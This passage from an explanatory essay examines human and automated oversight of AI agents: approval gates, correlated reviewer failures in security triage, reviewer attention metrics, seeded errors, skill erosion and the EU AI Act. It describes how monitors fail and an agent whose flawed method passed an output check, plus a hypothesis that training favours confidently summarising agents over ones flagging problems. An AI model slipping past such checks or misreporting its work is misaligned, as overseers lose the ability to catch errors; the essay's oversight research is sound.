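The reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI apply a general policy, but careful people may want different decisions. One traveller may be happy for an agent to give a booking service their location, while another would rather type in the departure city. A model of each person's past choices could apply these preferences without asking every time.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share in various situations. They then built a model that predicted each person's further decisions by giving a language model some of that person's earlier choices as examples and by looking for other participants with similar preferences.

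The model predicted 66.9% of choices correctly without any history of earlier decisions. Decisions from one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, to about 78%. Overall accuracy was 85.1%, and it reached 94.4% when the model answered only if it was highly confident and left the remaining decisions to the user.

The model's published error rates imply that about 70% of all decisions had the same answer, presumably to share the data. If the cases without history had a similar mix, a program that always gave that answer would have done slightly better on them than the model. The improvement from a few past choices is more interesting than the figure without history, because it suggests that people's preferences are consistent enough to learn.

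The participants made hypothetical choices about sharing data, so the results may not apply to deleting files or spending money. They also often granted too much or too little access, and a model trained on such choices will learn those mistakes.

This problem would be severe at an approval gate. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a model that approved everything would predict their answers with 97% accuracy but block nothing. Decisions that the principal made slowly, or reconsidered after seeing the consequences, would be better training data. Even these can't show what the principal would want in a situation they have never faced, which is where a request for approval is most useful.

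### Whether several reviewers cover for one another

Using several automated reviewers helps more when they make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 17% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same action 0.17 × 0.17 = 2.9% of the time. But if both accept the same vague statements as consent, the combined miss rate could stay close to 17%.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested automated alert review in security operations. They gave 1,247 network alerts, 225 of them related to attacks, to five AI approaches that all used GPT-4.1 and could search the surrounding records before dismissing or escalating each alert. One approach investigated in a single pass, another searched step by step, and a third took a majority vote among three investigations. The last two reviewed their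 own conclusions, one directly and the other by answering checking questions.

The best single approach caught 59.6% of the attacks. Combined, the five approaches caught 199 attacks (88%), so they often caught attacks that others missed. But all five missed the remaining 26. If their mistakes had been independent, with the same average miss rate, all five would have missed no more than about 10.

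Escalating every alert that any of the five approaches flagged would also increase the human workload. Analysts would receive 27% of all alerts (the 199 attacks and 143 harmless alerts), compared with 8.5% to 14% for each approach alone. Requiring all five to agree would eliminate the false alarms but catch only 32 attacks. The approach that used a majority vote caught 45.8% of attacks, fewer than the single pass.

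Asking a model to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it corrected. One self-review approach corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 correct ones into errors, while the other corrected 25 and introduced 132 errors. The first approach made most of its changes without new evidence, so the model had mainly reinterpreted information it already had.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system with separate roles. One agent plans the investigation and commits to a conclusion, and another runs the searches. A third challenges the conclusion without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a judge decides or asks for more evidence. The system requires stronger support to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, because a dismissed alert may never be looked at again. With the same model, this system missed only 7 attacks and escalated 18.4% of alerts.

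This approach missed only 7 attacks, so it must have caught at least 19 of the 26 that the other five approaches all missed. The model was therefore able to catch most of them. The other five approaches failed partly because they often treated a search that found nothing as a sign of safety, and adding more reviewers that did the same would not have helped much.

The researchers designed the new system after studying failures on the same alerts, so it may do worse on other alerts. The test was also unusually uniform, with two detection rules, both about failed requests to a web server, producing 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. With hindsight, a fixed rule that escalated those two types would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly more than the four-agent system caught.

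Nobody could have relied on that rule in advance, but it shows why different kinds of delegate may catch more of each other's errors than copies of the same kind. A sandbox, a fixed rule and a language model are likely to fail for different reasons, while two language models with similar training and instructions may well fail in the same cases. This study used only one model, so it can't show how much a second would help.

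### Other people and the span of control

A principal can delegate approvals to another person, who can understand the context, refuse, and answer for the decision. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that this may even be cheaper for consequential tasks, because monitoring an AI delegate closely enough can cost more than employing a person. But human delegates have the same limits on time and attention as the principal, and someone has to supervise them.

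*Span of control*, a term from management research, is the number of workers one manager can direct effectively. It is the organisational counterpart of fan-out. Tomašev and colleagues explain that it depends on the task, the abilities of everyone involved and how much the organisation values reliability over cost. They call for research on how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error, but don't give a number.

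The time needed to recheck delegates' work limits how many delegates a principal can supervise. Suppose each human delegate reviews 84 proposals a day and the principal rechecks a random 10% of them. Each delegate adds 8.4 checks a day, so a principal who can also do 84 careful reviews a day can supervise ten delegates, who together handle 840 proposals. Rechecking 5% allows 20 delegates, but the principal then examines only about one in 20 of their mistakes.

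Differences in rank can make a delegate less useful. Aviation researchers introduced the term *authority gradient* for a gap in experience or status large enough to impede communication. A junior engineer who covers the approval queue for the head of the department may hesitate to reject a proposal from the head's agent. The head may also assume that the junior engineer knows which servers are live and leave this out of the instructions.

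Tomašev and colleagues expect similar problems between AI agents, since a model that tends to follow instructions may not question a bad request. They also warn about the *zone of indifference*, the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without thinking. In a long chain, each delegate may pass on a task that looks acceptable while its original conditions are gradually lost. If each handover preserves a condition 95% of the time, the condition is still in place after three handovers only about 86% of the time.

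Their remedy is for agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a human to verify them. This would bring back some of the interruptions that delegation was meant to remove, so it seems best suited to irreversible actions. Tomašev and colleagues likewise recommend stricter limits on authority for irreversible tasks. Their framework draws on research about human organisations, and they don't test it on working systems.

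### How experienced users share the work

People who use agents often seem to delegate approval while keeping the right to intervene. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, users with 750 sessions approve everything automatically about twice as often as new users, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more.

The increase in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that experienced users correct the agent more often. A new user can stop a bad command by rejecting the prompt, but someone who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may simply replace rejections. Claude Code also asked for approval by default when the data were collected, and some users may have needed time to find the setting they wanted. People who continue for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

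Anthropic's employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. More experience therefore doesn't always lead to more intervention, at least when the agent is also improving.

The agent can also hand a decision back to the user even when nothing has blocked it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval or confirmation accounted for 11%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

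Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical.

Interrupting works only if the user notices that something is going wrong. Anthropic warns that noticing becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands, and that interrupting is much less likely to work for someone supervising several agents. The user must also understand the work well enough to recognise a mistake, a skill that may weaken when a delegate handles most of the decisions.

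## Testing and maintaining the reviewer's attention

Delegation still leaves some decisions with a person, usually the ones with the most serious consequences. It is hard to tell whether that person examines them, because careful and reflexive approvals look the same in the log.

### Five measures of review

Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long proposals wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they override the agent and how many seeded errors they catch. A *seeded error* is a known bad proposal that an organisation puts into the queue to test whether the reviewer catches it. With the approval rate added, there are five measures:

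| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A sudden change in the agent, the queue or the reviewer | Whether the approvals were right |
| Time per decision | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the proposal | Whether a long review was attentive |
| Override rate | Fewer objections as a session goes on | Whether the objections were right |
| Queue age | Whether reviewers keep up with the agents | How well they review |
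| Detection of seeded errors | How often reviewers catch errors like the seeded ones | How often they catch other errors |

When reviewers can only approve or reject a proposal, the override rate is 100% minus the approval rate. Neither rate distinguishes careful reviewers from careless ones when few proposals are harmful.

Time per decision is more useful, but an average can be misleading. A reviewer who spends a minute on each of 100 proposals has the same average as one who clicks through 90 in 5 seconds each and spends over 9 minutes on each of the other 10. The second may be the better reviewer if those 10 were the risky proposals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time grows with the complexity of the agent's work. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on both a 5-line code change and a 500-line one can't have read the longer one.

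A falling override rate could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped objecting. Comparing the first and second halves of each session helps to separate the two, because improvements in the agent wouldn't lower the rate in the second half of every session. This works only if proposals arrive in no particular order of risk. To reliably detect a fall in the override rate from 4% to 2%, an organisation would need about 1,140 reviews from each half, which would take about 27 working days at 84 reviews a day.

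Queue age measures capacity, and rubber-stamping is the quickest way to improve it. A manager who rewards short queues may therefore get less review.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, for example by opening the files that a command would delete. They present this as a new idea and don't test it. They warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick decisions look bad can leave a prompt open while reading email.

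### What seeded errors can measure

Seeded errors test detection directly. Anthropic gave each of its 1,053 testers only one, but an organisation can give the same reviewer many.

Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors. The estimated detection rate is 60%, but with only 20 tests chance plays a large part. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of tests and $z = 1.96$, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the 95% interval:

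$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is roughly 39% to 78%. For a colleague who catches 16, it is 58% to 92%, so 20 tests are too few to tell which of them is better. With 60 caught out of 100, the interval narrows to 50% to 69%. At two seeded errors a day, 20 tests take ten working days and 100 take fifty, so it may be better to pool several reviewers' results and judge the review process as a whole.

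The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many harmful proposals the reviewer missed. If the same reviewer rejected 9 real harmful proposals in that period, and real ones were about as hard to catch as the seeded ones, there were probably about 9/0.6 = 15 in total, of which the reviewer missed 6. The ends of the interval for the detection rate give a range of 3 to 14 missed.

The main weakness of seeding errors is that somebody has to think of them. Seeded errors that are cruder than real ones make reviewers look better than they are, and ones that look artificial can teach reviewers to spot the test. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying the organisation's own past near misses. They recommend first establishing the right answer with plenty of time and resources, then seeing what reviewers catch under their normal load. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 errors with enough time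 but a similar group catches only 12 at the usual pace, the problem is probably workload or attention. If both groups catch 12, the reviewers may lack the knowledge to recognise the rest.

The test also needs proposals known to be harmless, so that it measures false alarms. The software must stop a seeded command from running if the reviewer approves it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A reviewer who spots every seeded error but has no authority to stop the agent would pass the test without preventing any harm. Reid and colleagues therefore want reviewers to be able to halt an agent, revoke its tool access and roll back its actions.

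### Whether seeding improves detection

If people miss rare targets partly because they expect none, seeded errors might help by making targets more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* by having students search for letters on a screen. In the first experiment, 102 people looked for a T among misshapen Ls, and 10% of 250 ordinary trials contained a T. Adding 50 "probe" trials, in which the software circled the target after each answer, increased the share of targets people found in the ordinary trials. It made no difference whether the probe trials were grouped together or scattered among the others, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

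The probes improved detection only for the kinds of target they contained. In the second experiment, 160 people looked for both Ts and Os. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more its detection improved, and detection of a letter that never appeared in them did not improve.

Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain this. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. People inspected no more items before answering that there was no target, but they looked first at shapes that resembled the more common probe. If the same happens when people review commands, a reviewer who keeps catching seeded deletions in the wrong folder will look harder at folder names and may be no better at noticing a billing error. Seeded errors should therefore cover the kinds of harm the organisation most wants to prevent.

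A fourth experiment tested whether the feedback was necessary. Detection of the letter that appeared in most of the probes rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and this gain didn't depend significantly on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because without it a person who misses a probe never learns that it contained a target. Feedback after every trial seems to increase misses when targets are rare, but feedback on probes is different because every probe contains a target.

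Earlier work found an increase in false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes how Wolfe and colleagues gave people 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a weapon, and inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained one. People received feedback only during the bursts. They missed no more weapons in the ordinary images than in the bursts, but raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. Two later studies, one of cervical-cancer screeners and one of airport screeners, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but their task produced so few that a small shift towards saying yes would have been hard to detect.

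The effect of bursts fades within a few dozen images, so Chen and Howe looked for a better method. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides when they disagree. Chen and Howe compared this with a protocol in which one person reads each image and the time saved goes to *catch trials*, extra images that always contain a target. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

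In the first experiment, which used letters, people probably found more targets with catch trials but also raised more false alarms, and the odds that sensitivity had improved were only about 3 to 1. With fuzzy ovals that imitated tumours, people again found more targets and raised more false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same with and without catch trials. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

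That result is less discouraging for approval queues than it sounds. Catch trials did about as well as a second reader, and a shift towards rejecting more proposals is worthwhile if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. But the evidence is thin. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, none of them radiologists, and neither tested a single reader working without catch trials, so they can't show how much the catch trials added.

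Airports have used seeded errors for years. Threat image projection inserts fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of real bags, and screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data on the system are classified, so outsiders can't say how large the benefit is.

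Seeding also uses up reviews. In the fourth letter experiment, a quarter of all trials were probes. At that rate, 21 of a reviewer's 84 daily reviews would be seeded errors, leaving 63 for real proposals. Even if seeding raised the detection rate from 70.5% to 78.9%, a reviewer who takes proposals at random would catch about 16% less real harm than without seeding. In the earlier example, where the queue is sorted by risk, the seeded errors would displace only the least risky proposals, and the reviewer would catch about 6.4 harmful proposals a day instead of 5.8. Losing two reviews a day to seeded errors would barely reduce the harm caught in either case, but two may be too few to change what a reviewer expects.

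### Load limits, breaks, rotation and second readers

The evidence that reviewers' attention declines is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of maintaining it. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer but don't say what it should be. An organisation could look for its own limit by comparing the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch early and late in a session. To reliably detect a fall from 70% to 50%, it would need about 90 seeded errors in each half, or 180 in total. A team of ten, with each person reviewing two seeded errors a day, could collect that many in nine working days.

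Breaks have the most direct support, from Mackworth's wartime experiments, but they probably help less with habituation, which wore off only partly overnight in the study of security warnings. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks but give no figures for their length or frequency.

They also recommend rotating people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, and sharing long periods of oversight among several people. This is plausible but untested for approval queues. Habituation to one kind of notification can carry over to another, so moving a reviewer to a different queue of prompts may help less than moving them to other work. Rotation also brings in people who know less about what the agents have been doing.

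A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches 60% of harmful proposals, together they catch 84%. If the second catches only 30% of what the first missed, the total is 72%. Wolfe and colleagues found that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, but another laboratory study found that double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect.

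The second reader could review other proposals instead. Two people who each do 84 reviews can split 168 proposals and catch 60% of the harm in them. If they both read the same 84, they catch at most 84% of the harm in those proposals, assuming their mistakes are independent. If all 168 are equally risky, splitting them prevents over 40% more harm. Double reading therefore suits a small number of proposals that are much more dangerous than the rest. The second reader should decide before seeing the first reader's answer, for the same reason that reviewers should decide before seeing an automated checker's verdict.

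Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for humans, to keep them engaged and preserve their skills. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want reviewers to do the underlying work regularly without AI. A reviewer who spends 40 minutes a day on such work has time for 74 careful reviews instead of 84. Neither group measures how much the organisation benefits, which depends on how much skill people would otherwise lose.

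### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let an agent do the work get less practice at looking for evidence, questioning assumptions and building knowledge, which are the abilities they need when the agent fails. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators, who get out of practice because the automation works well, but who must take over when something unusual happens.

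The evidence that using AI agents erodes people's skills is still weak. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of "deskilling" and reduced critical thinking, complaints from developers who find supervision stultifying, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed lower brain connectivity. Lower connectivity during an assisted task may only mean that the task was easier. Interviews and complaints can show that people feel distant from code they didn't write, but people can lack context without having lost skill. To show skill loss, researchers would have to test the same people without the agent before and after months of using it, and compare them with people who kept working by hand.

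Beginners may never acquire the skill that experienced reviewers risk losing. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed far fewer silent defects than advanced programmers did. If agents do the work that would have turned beginners into advanced programmers, an organisation could run short of good reviewers even if its current ones keep their skills.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight may reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. A tired reviewer approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training on those approvals could favour agents that produce confident summaries over agents that draw attention to problems. This is a hypothesis, and they don't show that it has happened.

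### Right answers by the wrong method

Reviewers also need to be able to examine how an agent produced its result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range. The researchers noticed that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", as the lead researcher put it, only when they reviewed how the agent had produced it.

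A reviewer who checked only the output would have approved this work, but the same method could give a badly wrong answer with the next group of flies. Seeded errors should therefore include some faulty methods that happen to give correct results.

Checking the method can take far longer than checking the answer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, more than seven times the 4 minutes the running example allows for a review.

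The lead researcher had a quicker check for another task, classifying a fly's leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their positions on a graph should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. Passi and Singh argue that developers should show users such cues instead of complete logs. But even a good cue misses some errors. If the agent passes data between a programming language that counts from 0 and one that counts from 1, every label can shift by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

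This study covers one laboratory that existed to find agents' failures, so its staff had more time and reason to look for them than most reviewers do. It shows how such errors escape notice, but not how common they are.

Passi and Singh conclude that users must be able to intervene, know what the system can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, and have real control over it. The ability to pause a system is of little use to someone who can't tell when to pause it. They want developers and employers to share responsibility for meeting these requirements, because users otherwise take the blame for failures they had no practical way to prevent. Mitchell and colleagues reach similar conclusions, but this isn't independent support, since Passi co-wrote both works.

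### Whether to repair the reviewer or the queue

Mitchell and colleagues want designers to treat the overseer's needs as being as important as the agent's capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have put more effort into sparing people routine approvals, through sandboxes and automated reviewers such as auto mode. Mitchell and colleagues also favour automated checks and limits within which an agent can act without approval. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a better review queue can help if the reviewer is losing the ability to judge proposals.

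The best argument for removing routine approvals is that reviewers gain almost nothing from them. Repeatedly approving `npm test` doesn't make anyone a better programmer, and the habit may make them worse at noticing a dangerous command. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Even if people do several times better on their own projects than they did in the experiment, asking them about everything seems a poor use of their attention.

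The best reply is that automation then leaves people with only the rare and difficult cases, which require the most skill and context, while giving them fewer chances to build either. Somebody also has to notice when automated reviewers fail, and a person who hasn't looked at the agent's work for weeks is poorly prepared to do so.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three further objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is still unfolding. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that tired people don't read them closely and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that no existing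 system justifies this assumption, and that training on human preferences can't correct the problem if people prefer fluent and agreeable answers.

The first reply seems the weakest. Agents differ from search engines, but that doesn't show people can't adapt to them. Experienced Claude Code users have already changed how they supervise it. The second reply is better supported, because in several medical experiments explanations did little to help people reject wrong advice.

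Organisations could resolve much of the dispute by treating approval and practice as separate activities. If reviewers keep their skills by doing the work, an organisation can automate routine approvals and use some of the saved time for unassisted work. Removing 20 routine four-minute reviews a day would free 80 minutes. However, employers may keep all the saved time and skip the practice, because the harm from lost skill appears much later.

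### Article 14 and Green's objection

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, sets legal requirements for the reviewer's attention. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must enable overseers to understand the systems' limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override output, and stop the systems. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt from this requirement where it is disproportionate under the law.

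None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Many coding agents will probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

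Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training doesn't prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the law's focus on providers as inadequate for dealing with bias caused by design and context. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual, but the employer decides whether the reviewer has 4 minutes or 20 seconds for each case.

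Ben Green made a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After surveying 41 such policies, Green argued that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. Requiring it anyway can legitimise a faulty system, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the system is fit for use. Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

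In the Act's defence, Article 14 is only one of several requirements, and it treats human oversight as a way to address risks that remain after the others have been met. It also requires oversight to be effective, which a regulator could interpret as a need for evidence. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves its use. Seeded errors could supply some of that evidence if the agency tested reviewers at their normal workload and also reported their false alarms. Twenty seeded errors would give only a rough estimate, since reviewers who caught 12 could plausibly be missing anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths of such errors.
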